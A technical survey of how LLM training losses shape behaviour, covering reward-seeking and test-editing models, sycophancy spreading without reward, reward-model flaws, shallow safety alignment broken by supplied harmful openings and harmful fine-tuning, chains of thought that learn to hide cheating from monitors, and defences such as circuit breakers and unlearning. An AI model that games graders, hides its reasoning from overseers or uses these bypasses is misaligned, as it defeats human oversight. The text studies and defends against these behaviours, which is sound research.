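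The same formula explains why rare behaviour is learned slowly at first. Suppose a single adjustable score controls the probability $p$ of a response with reward 1, and all other responses earn 0. The expected gradient for that score is then $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.1, and about a millionth for a one-in-a-million exploit. Growth accelerates as the exploit becomes more common.

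In the simplest version, every token in a response gets the same multiplier. If a correct solution contains an arithmetic slip and corrects it a hundred tokens later, GRPO raises the probability of both the slip and the correction, with the same multiplier of +1.73. Over many samples, slips also appear in failed solutions, and the negative multipliers there outweigh the positive ones if slips reduce success. Phrases that merely tend to accompany success still become more likely. PPO, the algorithm behind the early RLHF systems, trains a second network to predict the final score from each position, so it can give tokens different amounts of credit. GRPO avoids training that network.

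This calculation doesn't use activations, so the reward doesn't constrain them as long as the text stays the same. In practice, the weight changes that improve reasoning have a simple structure. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026) broke each matrix of weight changes into components and found that the largest component alone recovered over 99 percent of the performance gains. Each component responds to one direction in a layer's input and changes the layer's output along one direction. The result covers only reasoning scores, and the smaller components could still matter for other behaviour.

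### Traits that rise without a reward

Because the reward for an output applies to every token in it, training can spread a trait that the grader doesn't score. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct before training, and 60 percent of the correct answers and 20 percent of the wrong ones sound confident. Overall, 40 percent of answers sound confident. If training raises the share of correct answers to 90 percent and those two rates stay the same, 56 percent of answers will sound confident.

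Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give the general rule. Let $s$ measure a trait in a response, and let $\omega$ be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old probabilities is 1, so the change in the average trait is

$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \mathrm{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

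In the example, $\omega$ is 1.8 for correct answers and 0.2 for wrong ones, and the covariance is 0.16. This formula is part of the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which describes how a trait spreads through a population when it is correlated with reproductive success.

Soubki and colleagues tested it by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, on multiple-choice arithmetic. The prompts included a user's hint, which was correct 10 to 90 percent of the time depending on the training run, but the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They measured sycophancy by comparing how often the model chose a particular wrong answer when the hint suggested it and when the hint suggested a different wrong answer. The sum of the covariances over 100 updates closely matched the measured change in sycophancy.

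For a trait in the activations, the equation needs a second term, $\mathbb{E}[\omega\,\Delta s]$, because an update can change the model's activations on the same text. In their experiment on internal features, the researchers avoided this term by training only the layers above the one they measured. Ordinary training usually changes the lower layers too, and reweighting the text then explains only part of how an internal trait changes.

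### Learning to please the grader

Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about what would score well and acts accordingly, is a much more worrying trait than a confident tone. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward hacking. A simple game-playing program can hack its reward without any concept of reward. A coding model is reward-seeking if it decides not to hard-code the answers to a test because a grader might notice, even though its behaviour is what the developers wanted.

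Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment with invented documents to detect this motive. Their first version described only one party's preferences, and it failed because models inferred that other authorities would like the same coding style. The final version therefore sets the grader's preference against another party's. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers a compact way of building lists and users prefer explicit loops, and another copy learns the reverse. The difference between the two copies' code shows whose preference has more influence. About 4,600 documents described each party's preference.

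The researchers applied this test to four checkpoints from the o3 training run, with 36 fine-tuned copies of each. The copies covered three choices of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the grader's advantage over each of the other three parties grew between the early and late checkpoints. Pairings without the grader changed comparatively little, so the model hadn't just become more responsive to authorities in general. In the test of broken promises, changing the documents raised the early checkpoint's rate from 24 to 40 percent, a shift of 16 percentage points, while the late checkpoint's rate shifted by 78 points. The gap also widened in a test that tempted the model to falsify a report.

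Training that visibly rewards cheating had an even clearer effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned during RLVR to edit the unit tests meant to check their code. When choosing between compact lists and loops, the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. For Kimi K2.5, the average shift was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

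The evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning has this effect is weaker. The o3 result comes from a single training run. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Olmo may have had a different kind of training, but the null result could also come from a poor set-up. Højmark and colleagues warn of this risk with new models, and they had to revise their own documents and fine-tuning recipe extensively before their results became reliable.

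The variety of the training tasks may explain the difference. Training in other coding environments doesn't reinforce a trick that works in only one, while working out what a grader checks can earn reward in all of them. In the toy mathematical model in *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even when it starts out very rare. If real training works the same way, the variety that developers normally add to stop models from learning narrow tricks also encourages reward-seeking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which has co-authors at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

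Broad generalisation can also be beneficial. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on realistic conversations to reward traits such as honesty and openness to correction, and found evidence that the benefits can spread beyond the training domains. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B with 100 steps of GRPO. Scores improved on domains outside the training data and on other alignment benchmarks, and the model became more resistant to prompts that assigned it a harmful persona. The results were much weaker on other models. The researchers attribute this mainly to the quality of their synthetic data and to newer models having less room to improve.

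Better scores on such benchmarks alone can't rule out reward-seeking, because a model that recognises a test can give the answers it expects the grader to like. Researchers can use activations as a partial check. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, steering the activations away from the model's representation of a grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward.

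### Flaws inside the reward model

A reward model's mistakes are reflected in its own activations. The model computes the reward as $r = w_r \cdot h$, where $w_r$ is the reward head and $h$ is the final activation for the prompt and response. Any feature of $h$ that points along $w_r$ raises the reward, even if it has nothing to do with quality.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) introduces RewardHackBench, a test with 1,203 pairs of responses. One response in each pair is good, and the other has a similar length and structure but contains a deliberate flaw, such as an invented legal authority or a missing step in the reasoning. Eight open reward models ranked the good response higher in 68 to 84 percent of the pairs. Some did far worse on particular flaws. When the flawed response left out necessary caveats, one 3-billion-parameter model ranked the good response higher in only 21 percent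 of pairs.

To repair a reward model, the researchers took the pairs that had fooled it and, for each kind of flaw, averaged the difference between the activations for the flawed and good responses. These averages span a small subspace. With $P$ for the projection onto that subspace, the edited reward head is

$$w_r^{\text{new}} = w_r - \alpha P w_r$$

A reward head of $(1,1)$ might track accuracy with its first coordinate and an unjustified tone of certainty with its second. With $\alpha = 1$, the edited head is $(1,0)$, and certainty no longer affects the score. With $\alpha = 1.25$, it is $(1,-0.25)$, and certainty lowers the score. Liu and colleagues chose values of $\alpha$ between 1.10 and 2.50 for their eight models, so every edited head penalises the targeted features it used to reward.

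The edit requires no training. It raised the rate at which the models preferred the good response by an average of 21 percentage points on the kinds of flaw it targeted, 14 points more than the better of two fine-tuning methods did. On other kinds of flaw, five models improved and three got worse by up to 2 points. Some losses on a separate benchmark were larger, including a fall from 36 to 29 percent in mathematics for one model.

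Further tests suggest that a preference for polished prose does not fully explain the weakness. The researchers estimated a style direction from the difference between long and short good responses. Removing only that direction did not help on average, removing only the rest of each hacking direction gained 5 points, and removing the complete hacking directions gained 17.

Liu and colleagues did not train a language model with the edited reward models. That would be a harder test, because training would search for high-scoring responses well beyond the 1,203 pairs, and any reward error outside the edited subspace would still affect the optimal policy through $\exp(r/\beta)$.

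## Losses on tokens: which positions are trained and what happens at the others

A reward for a whole answer usually multiplies the gradient at every token by the same number. With a token-level loss, the developer can choose which positions count. Take a text of tokens $z_1, z_2, \dots$ that includes both the prompt and the response. The standard loss is cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of each token given the tokens before it, and a mask $m_t$ sets the weight of each position:

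$$L = -\,\frac{\sum_t m_t \log p_\theta(z_t \mid z_{<t})}{\sum_t m_t}$$

The usual prompt mask sets $m_t$ to 0 on the prompt and 1 on the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that a loss on prompts can make the model memorise them.

That mask is a convention, and there is some evidence against it. In *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025) gave prompt tokens one weight and response tokens another, each between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2. They trained 525 models, one for each of 35 combinations of weights on each pairing of five base models with three datasets. The conventional weights never produced the best average score over five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and conversation. The best weights, usually low to moderate on the prompt and moderate to high on the response, raised the average score by about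 6.6 percent in relative terms. The gain exceeded 10 percent in six of the 15 pairings and was below 5 percent in the rest. Because they picked the best weights using the same benchmark scores, I expect a smaller gain on new tests.

They also found that training on the prompts alone often made a base model better at following instructions, although the loss included no response tokens. A mask removes a position from the loss, but the model uses the same weights at every position, so training on one part of a text also changes its behavior on the rest.

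### Early and late response tokens

Even when every response token has the same weight, training can change a model's predictions far more at some positions than at others. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, compared the chat versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with their base models. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers and measured the KL divergence between the chat and base models at every position in the answer. The divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later on, a pattern they call shallow safety alignment.

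A few opening words can be enough to make a model look safe. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its response with "I cannot" or "I apologize" for 96 percent of the harmful requests tested. Forcing the base model, which had no safety training, to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" reduced its rate of harmful responses from 68.6 to 2.1 percent.

The weakness follows from how the probability of a response breaks down into factors. For a harmful answer $h$ with first token $h_1$,

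$$p(h \mid x) = p(h_1 \mid x)\; p(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

If training lowers the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.45 to 0.0009. But if the response starts with $h_1$, the model still completes the harmful answer 90 percent of the time. Qi and colleagues tested this by supplying the start of a harmful answer. Llama-2-7B-Chat continued with harmful content in 42 percent of cases when given five tokens and in 57 percent when given 40.

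Ordinary training does little to prevent this. People who write example responses don't begin with dangerous instructions and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never samples a harmful opening, so it gets almost no practice at recovering from one.

Another reason is that tokens the model already predicts well produce small gradients. For a token with probability $p$, the gradient of the loss with respect to that token's own score has size $1-p$, which is 0.95 when $p$ is 0.05 and 0.02 when $p$ is 0.98. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) shows that base models are already good at continuing a refusal once it has started, so the later tokens teach them little. Its proof assumes that the probability of the next token eventually gets close to 1. In Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, that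 probability rose sharply after the first positions but levelled off nearer 0.5, where the gradient for a single token is still considerable. Over many examples, though, these gradients partly cancel, leaving only the gap between the model's probabilities and the token frequencies in the data. That gap can be small even when each token is hard to predict.

### Training the model to recover

To make the alignment deeper, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal abruptly followed between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer. The loss covered only the refusal, so the model used the harmful tokens as context but did not learn to write them. To preserve the model's other behaviour, the researchers also trained it on harmless requests paired with its own earlier answers.

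| Attack | Success rate before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial suffix on the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual sampling settings | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell slightly, from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. All three attacks became less effective, with the largest drop for the one that most resembled the training data.

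Further training is a separate threat. Fine-tuning the original chat model on 100 harmful examples raised its attack success rate from 1.5 to 87.9 percent in six gradient steps, and its output changed most in the first few tokens. The model trained on recovery examples was still vulnerable to harmful fine-tuning.

They therefore designed a fine-tuning loss that protects the opening. Its gradient is the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a weight for each token:

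$$w_t = 2\,\sigma\!\left(-\beta_t \log \frac{p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_{\text{aligned}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)$$

At the start of fine-tuning, the model being trained and the aligned model give each token the same probability, so every weight is 1. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight shrinks, and a larger $\beta_t$ makes it shrink faster. Suppose a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.10. With $\beta_t = 2$, the value the researchers used for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is 0.02 and learning at that position nearly stops. With $\beta_t = 0.1$, their value for later tokens, the weight is 0.89.

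After fine-tuning on the harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6 percent with this loss and 88.9 percent with the standard one. Performance on legitimate tasks fell somewhat. Llama's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 37.4 percent with this loss and 41.7 percent with the standard one, although Gemma's was about the same with both. The method is useful to a company that lets customers fine-tune its models through a service it controls. It can't protect a model whose weights are public, because an attacker can use another loss.

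### How the finding has held up

Later work has mostly accepted the diagnosis. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reviews the evidence and describes deep alignment as an open challenge. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026) selects tokens by how much their probabilities differ between the aligned and base models, and constrains those tokens during fine-tuning.

Several new training methods change the model's behavior further into the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains with DPO in stages and measures how strongly the trained model suppresses the tokens of unsafe responses. At positions 20 to 100, average suppression over three models was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for standard DPO, and the models also resisted supplied openings better. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that KL divergence from the base model stays high throughout responses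 to safety prompts and low on general ones.

A high KL divergence at late positions shows only that training changed the model there, and the change may have little to do with safety. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), models write an assessment of the conversation and commit to a decision before they reply. Both the safety-trained version and an unaligned version diverge from the base model at every position, because the base model starts answering at once. The divergence between the safety-trained and unaligned versions is more informative. It is spread over the assessment, peaks near the decision and then fades. Overwriting the decision made the reply safer or less safe, depending on the direction of the change. The method still leaves critical tokens, but they now come after the model has considered the request.

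Lyu and colleagues recommend training models to recover from any point in a response, choosing the points where the current model does worst. They argue that depth is the wrong target because a model tends to continue the existing text at every position, so harmful text even in the middle of a long refusal can make it stop refusing.

A model that keeps writing harmful text may still represent it as harmful. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally open an assistant's turn into the middle of a response and applies a linear probe to the activations there. These activations separated harmful from harmless responses much more clearly than the activation at the last generated token did, and the separation improved as the response grew longer. Shallow alignment therefore seems to occur partly because the model doesn't use information it already has.

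### Penalties on the prompt

A mask can also restrict the KL penalty in reinforcement learning to certain tokens, usually those of the response. For each sampled token, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* estimates the penalty as $\beta$ times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the trained model and the reference model. The penalty is meant partly to prevent reward hacking, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some recent training recipes leave it out. The penalty also has a drawback, since it restrains the same response tokens through which the model has to show what it has learned.

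*Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations*, a 2026 study, moves the penalty from the response to the prompt. The loss includes the KL divergence between the trained model's and the reference model's next-token predictions at each prompt token. In three tasks where ordinary training produced hack rates of up to 100 percent, this penalty kept them under 3 percent. Accuracy on the real task was as good or better, and the researchers didn't change the reward or the environment.

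A penalty on a model's predictions of the prompt works, even though nobody uses those predictions, because the response draws on the activations behind them. The researchers' explanation is that a model learns to hack partly by representing the task differently while it reads the prompt, and the penalty keeps the representation from changing.

They tested the explanation in two ways. Adding steering vectors to activations on the prompt gave a better trade-off between hack rate and accuracy than adding them on the response. Swapping prompt activations between models could transfer hacking to a model or reduce it. The swaps are the stronger evidence because they show that the prompt activations themselves can affect whether a model hacks.

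The prompt penalty still constrains activations only indirectly. As the calculation with $G$ showed, activations can change in many directions without altering the next-token prediction, so a model could in principle satisfy the penalty and still encode the task in a new way. That evidently didn't happen in these three tasks. It's less clear what would happen in long agentic tasks, where a model may discover a loophole in a tool's output long after reading the prompt.

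A KL penalty on the response can have a worse side effect than slow learning, which is that the model's written reasoning stops matching what it does. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained open models in a coding environment with known vulnerabilities and told them not to exploit these. The models learned to exploit them anyway. Their written reasoning matched their behavior in the run without a KL penalty but not in the run with one, possibly because the penalty covers the reasoning as well as the answer. A model can then earn the reward with the least penalty by reasoning like the reference model and changing only the final code. There was only one run of each kind, so the difference could also be chance.

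### How a penalty on the answer changes the reasoning

Many developers rely on the chain of thought to catch misbehaviour, but OpenAI showed in 2025 that penalising bad behaviour in the reasoning can teach a model to hide it. OpenAI advised training only against monitors that look at the final answer. Companies with such a policy have still broken it by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how an error exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. OpenAI disclosed in 2026 that it had accidentally graded reasoning while training several models. It found no clear loss of monitorability but couldn't rule out subtler effects, and it still aims to avoid grading reasoning.

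But leaving the reasoning out of the grade does not leave it out of the training. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes two routes by which a penalty on the answer spills over into the reasoning. Let $c$ be the reasoning, $a$ the answer, $R$ the reward for solving the task and $P$ a penalty computed from the answer alone. The policy-gradient update has a part for each piece of text:

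$$\text{update} \;\propto\; (R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; (R-P)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

In *parametric spillover*, the second term trains the model to write safe-looking answers. The same weights write the reasoning, so it starts to look safe too. *Conditional spillover* comes from the first term, which includes $P$ even though the grader never received the reasoning $c$. Suppose a model always solves its task by reading the solution from a file, and its reasoning admits this half the time. The answer mentions the file 80 percent of the time after an admission and 20 percent of the time otherwise. If solving the task gives a reward of 1 and mentioning the file in the answer subtracts 1, the average reward is 0.2 when the reasoning contains an admission and 0.8 when it doesn't. Training will therefore favour reasoning that doesn't admit reading the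 file.

The researchers block parametric spillover by using separate networks for the reasoning and the answer, an arrangement they call "mind and face". For conditional spillover, they use *reward targeting*, which removes $P$ from the first term, so both kinds of reasoning in the example would receive a reward of 1.

They tested these ideas in three environments and averaged the results over 10 runs.

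| Environment and model | Penalty on the answer | Effect on the reasoning | Result with both remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text puzzles in a terminal, Qwen3-8B | The word "verifier", or in other runs any talk of reading the checking code | Fewer mentions of reading the code | No spillover, and reward stays high |
| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial of degree 4 to 8, Qwen-14B | The fully expanded derivative | The expansion disappears | Most of it returns, with the same reward |
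| Questions with a hint that gives the answer, Qwen3-4B | Any mention of the hint | Far fewer mentions of the hint | Mentions return, but reward is close to zero |

In the terminal environment, the researchers randomised the answers so that the model could succeed reliably only by reading the solution from the checking script. It kept submitting correct answers, so it must still have been reading them. The questions with hints worked similarly. The polynomial result is less clear, because the product rule gives the answer without the full expansion, so a missing expansion may mean that the model changed its method. The combined remedies failed on the questions with hints, which is a serious limitation. Either remedy alone kept the reasoning informative there but lowered the reward.

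An earlier note by the same group, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT (Research Note)* (lukemarks, jacob_drori and colleagues, 2025), describes an experiment in which Qwen3-4B had to find the size of the largest island in a grid, but the researchers had altered the target so that the model could succeed only by cheating. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, pointed out in a reply that the cheat needed little or no reasoning, that there was only one task, and that the reward function seemed designed to produce obfuscation. The judge saw only the explanation around the command with which the model cheated, not the command itself. The pass rate also fell by 11 percentage points as the judge's penalty score for the reasoning fell from about 0.32 to 0.13.

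The last objection has weakened since lukemarks and colleagues extended one of the runs with the judge from 10,000 episodes to 40,000. The score for the reasoning fell to 0.05, while the pass rate rose to 87 percent, above the earlier average of 82.6. The later paper also added more tasks, but its environments were still artificial, its models were small, and its penalties targeted behaviour that the model was expected to need. Tomek Korbak, another researcher who replied, suspected that spillover would shrink with larger models and more training in reasoning. He also noted that a penalty on a single word might lower that word's score everywhere, which could explain some of the word-penalty results but not the ones with a judge.

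### Unhelpful reasoning without any penalty

Spillover requires a grader that penalizes some property of the answer. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, show that reasoning can become uninformative even without such a penalty, when the reward differs from the stated task. They trained three models on three tasks. One prompt set a word limit, but the reward favoured responses that exceeded it. Another asked for a fair comparison of two equally good responses, but the reward favoured whichever came from Gemini. The coding task rewarded solutions that passed some but not all of the tests.

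The models hacked in 87 percent of cases on average, compared with 5 percent for control models trained on the correct reward. A monitor that read the reasoning flagged only 18 percent of the hacks. In the first task, some models reasoned about staying within the word limit and then wrote three times that amount. In some coding runs, the reasoning shrank to phrases such as "Output code". The models had learned what the reward favoured without learning to write about it in their reasoning. Removing the word limit from the prompt did not help on average, so the problem doesn't require an open contradiction between prompt and reward.

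The researchers' remedy relies on the models' tendency to discuss whatever is in the prompt. A second language model compares high- and low-scoring answers from the first training run and proposes descriptions of what the reward favours. The researchers keep the description that most improves an untrained model's score. They then train again from the start, with the description in the prompt for half of the samples. They remove the description when they compute the loss, so the model learns to bring up the reward unprompted. The monitor then caught 85 percent of hacks. It also flagged more of the correctly trained control models, especially in the comparison task, and most of the models kept hacking about as often as before.

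Another approach rewards reasoning that is informative about the answer. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) uses mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, as an extra reward during reinforcement learning. A model could raise this score by copying its answer into its reasoning, so the researchers checked for this. On a set of programming problems, the full answer never appeared word for word in the reasoning, and the two shared five or more consecutive tokens in fewer than 10 percent of samples. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) applies the same measure after reinforcement learning, without task rewards or feedback from a monitor, to try to restore monitorability that training has damaged.

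### A decline that shows up in the activations

In *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs*, Mao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that accepts images and text, with GRPO on safety questions about pictures. Over 200 steps, the reward rose from 0.617 to 0.852, while monitorability rose from 0.648 to 0.685 around step 80 and then fell to 0.394.

To measure monitorability, the researchers labelled each response as auditable or not, using its safety score and a separate model's judgement of the reasoning. A monitor without access to the image then had to predict the label. The monitorability score is the share of auditable responses the monitor labelled correctly multiplied by the share of non-auditable responses it labelled correctly, so random guessing gives 0.25. A low score does not imply deception, because, as the researchers acknowledge, the measure can't distinguish reasoning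 that hides its basis from reasoning that has merely become shorter.

Training changed the balance in the text between details of the picture and stock phrases such as "Identify the object that is the subject of the question". To find the matching change in the activations, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. As training went on, the features for stock phrases became harder to tell apart from those for visual details. Suppressing 20 stock-phrase features in each of the selected layers of the trained model raised monitorability by 0.093 more than suppressing randomly chosen features, so these features account for only part of the decline in monitorability.

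Their training method, TAME, adds a loss on those features. With $a_i$ for the strength of feature $i$ in the trained model and $a_i^{\text{ref}}$ for its strength in the model before reinforcement learning,

$$L_{\text{SAE}} = \sum_i \max(0,\; a_i - a_i^{\text{ref}})^2$$

The loss is zero unless a feature becomes stronger than it was originally. TAME combines this loss with a second component that works on text. Every 10 steps, GPT-4o writes new guidance telling the model to include concrete visual details, and the model uses it to retry its low-scoring answers. The model is then trained on the improved attempts without the guidance in the prompt.

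| Training on the safety questions | Monitorability |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.394 |
| GRPO with a reward for monitorable reasoning | 0.463 |
| Text component only | 0.478 |
| Text component and a loss on random features | 0.484 |
| Feature loss only | 0.483 |
| TAME | 0.561 |

The selected features added 0.083 to the text component, while random features added almost nothing, so the choice of features mattered. In a blinded comparison, people found TAME's reasoning easier to audit but less fluent. Each result comes from a single training run.

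However, the comparison with GRPO makes TAME look better than it should. Mao and colleagues stopped TAME near step 100, when its reward levelled off, and compared it with GRPO after 200 steps. TAME's final monitorability was below both the 0.648 at which training began and the 0.685 that ordinary GRPO had around step 80. A fairer test would compare the two methods at the same reward, since a developer could also limit the drop in monitorability by stopping GRPO early and accepting a lower reward.

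## Losses that move harmful activations: rerouting, bending and training under internal perturbation

TAME's feature loss only stops some features from growing stronger. A more drastic activation-level loss moves the activations that harmful text produces to a different place. This is meant to stop a harmful answer even after it has begun, which shallow safety alignment does not do.

### Circuit breakers

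Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, fine-tune a model so that harmful text no longer produces its old activations. Let $x_s$ be harmful text and $x_r$ text on which the model should stay the same. With $h$ for the activations of a frozen copy and $h'$ for those of the model in training, the loss is

$$L = c_s\,\max\big(0,\ \cos(h(x_s),\,h'(x_s))\big) + c_r\,\big\|h'(x_r) - h(x_r)\big\|$$

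The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If the old activation is $(1,0)$, the cosine term is 0.6 for a new activation of $(0.6, 0.8)$ and 0 for $(0,1)$, $(0,50)$ and $(-1,0)$. The term is therefore zero across half of the activation space, and the loss does not determine which part of that half the model uses.

The distance term keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. The original algorithm uses the plain distance, whose gradient has the same size however small the drift, though some later papers square it. During training, $c_s$ falls from its starting value $\alpha$ to $\alpha/2$, and $c_r$ rises from zero to $\alpha/2$.

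An uncensored model wrote the harmful examples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct normally refuses harmful requests, so the researchers removed the requests and kept only the answers to get harmful activations from it. They also added refusals to the text on which its activations should stay the same, which preserved the model's ordinary way of declining. They computed the loss at layers 10 and 20 and trained LoRA adapters in layers 0 to 20. Training took 150 steps, or about 20 minutes on one GPU.

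| Percent, except MT-Bench | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B, adversarially trained | Mistral-7B, circuit breakers | Llama-3-8B | Llama-3-8B, circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, average | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |
| Start of a harmful answer supplied | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Adversarial suffix | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Harmless requests refused | 2.0 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 6.2 |
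| MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10 | 7.60 | 6.00 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |

The averages cover plain harmful requests and nine attacks. R2D2, which was adversarially trained against suffix attacks, resisted those slightly better than the models with circuit breakers did, but resisted most others much less well. Circuit breakers also reduced harmful tool use. When the researchers forced Llama-3 to begin with a function call, circuit breakers cut its compliance with harmful requests from 82 to 14 percent.

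Zou and colleagues argued that the method doesn't depend on the attack, because the activations behind a harmful answer are the same whatever prompt produced it. But their tests show that its effect varies with the kind of harm in the training data. Models trained on a single category of harm resisted that category best, and training on cybercrime carried over to other categories less well than training on the broader category of harmful and illegal activities.

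Much of the benefit may also be available without moving any activations. The researchers trained a small neural network to recognise harmful activations in the original Llama-3 and stopped generation when it flagged a token. Average attack success in five settings fell from 32.6 percent to 6.8 percent with this monitor and to 3.1 percent with circuit breakers, at the same rate of refusals on harmless requests. However, the attacks were not designed to evade the monitor.

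### Random targets, clusters and margins

Circuit breakers grew out of a method for unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a trained model. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced 4,157 multiple-choice questions about knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons, along with a method to lower a model's score on them. An early version pushed activations along the difference between the prompts "You are a novice at" a hazardous topic and "You are an expert at" it. The revised method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), uses a random unit vector $u$ instead:

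$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \big\|h'(x_f) - c\,u\big\|^2 + \alpha\,\big\|h'(x_r) - h(x_r)\big\|^2$$

Here $x_f$ is text about the unwanted topic, and the large constant $c$ sets the length of the target. The loss applies to one layer, and training changes only that layer and the two before it. RMU gives the model a definite but meaningless target. In 4,096 dimensions, two independent random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so a random target would also nearly satisfy the circuit breakers' cosine term.

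On Zephyr-7B, RMU reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 63.7 to 31.2 percent, where guessing gives 25. Average accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent, but accuracy fell much more in virology and computer security, the subjects closest to the unlearned topics. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) found that one word from a forgotten topic can make such a model misbehave on a harmless question. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) proposes disturbing only selected features to reduce this kind of damage.

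RMU is also sensitive to the choice of layer. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found it less effective in middle and later layers. Their version scales the target to the length of the original activation and works in most layers.

Representation bending, or RepBend, goes back to measuring movement from the old activations. Yousefpour, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Bending for Large Language Model Safety*, combine four terms:

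$$L_{\text{bend}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|v_s\| - \alpha\|v_u\| - \beta\,\overline{\cos}(A_u) + \gamma\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The vectors $v_s$ and $v_u$ are the changes in activations on safe and unsafe text. $\overline{\cos}(A_u)$ is the average cosine between the new activations on different unsafe prompts, so maximising it pulls those activations toward a common direction, which the researchers hope will correspond to refusal. The KL term keeps token probabilities on safe text close to the original, so the loss applies to both activations and token probabilities.

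The term $-\alpha\|v_u\|$ has no lower limit, so training can keep reducing the loss by pushing unsafe activations ever further away. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, avoid this with a margin $m$. For harmful text, with $\bar h'$ for the average new harmful activation in the batch and $d$ for distance, they use

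$$L_{\text{harm}} = \max\big(0,\ d(h',\,\bar h') - d(h',\,h) + m\big)$$

Suppose the margin is 2 and the new activation is 1 away from the harmful average. If it is 2 away from its old position, the loss is 1. Once it is 3 away, the loss is zero and the push stops. A matching term keeps harmless activations near their old positions and away from the harmful average. Neither circuit breakers nor RepBend explicitly separates harmless activations from harmful ones in this way.

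Simko and colleagues tested whether the separation carries over to new formats by translating harmful examples into five languages and randomising their capitalisation. They compared how far training had moved the activations on each altered example and on the original, and took the worst case for each. Activations on the altered examples had moved 63 percent as far as on the originals with circuit breakers, 70 percent with RepBend and 80 percent with the new loss.

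### The same model under several losses

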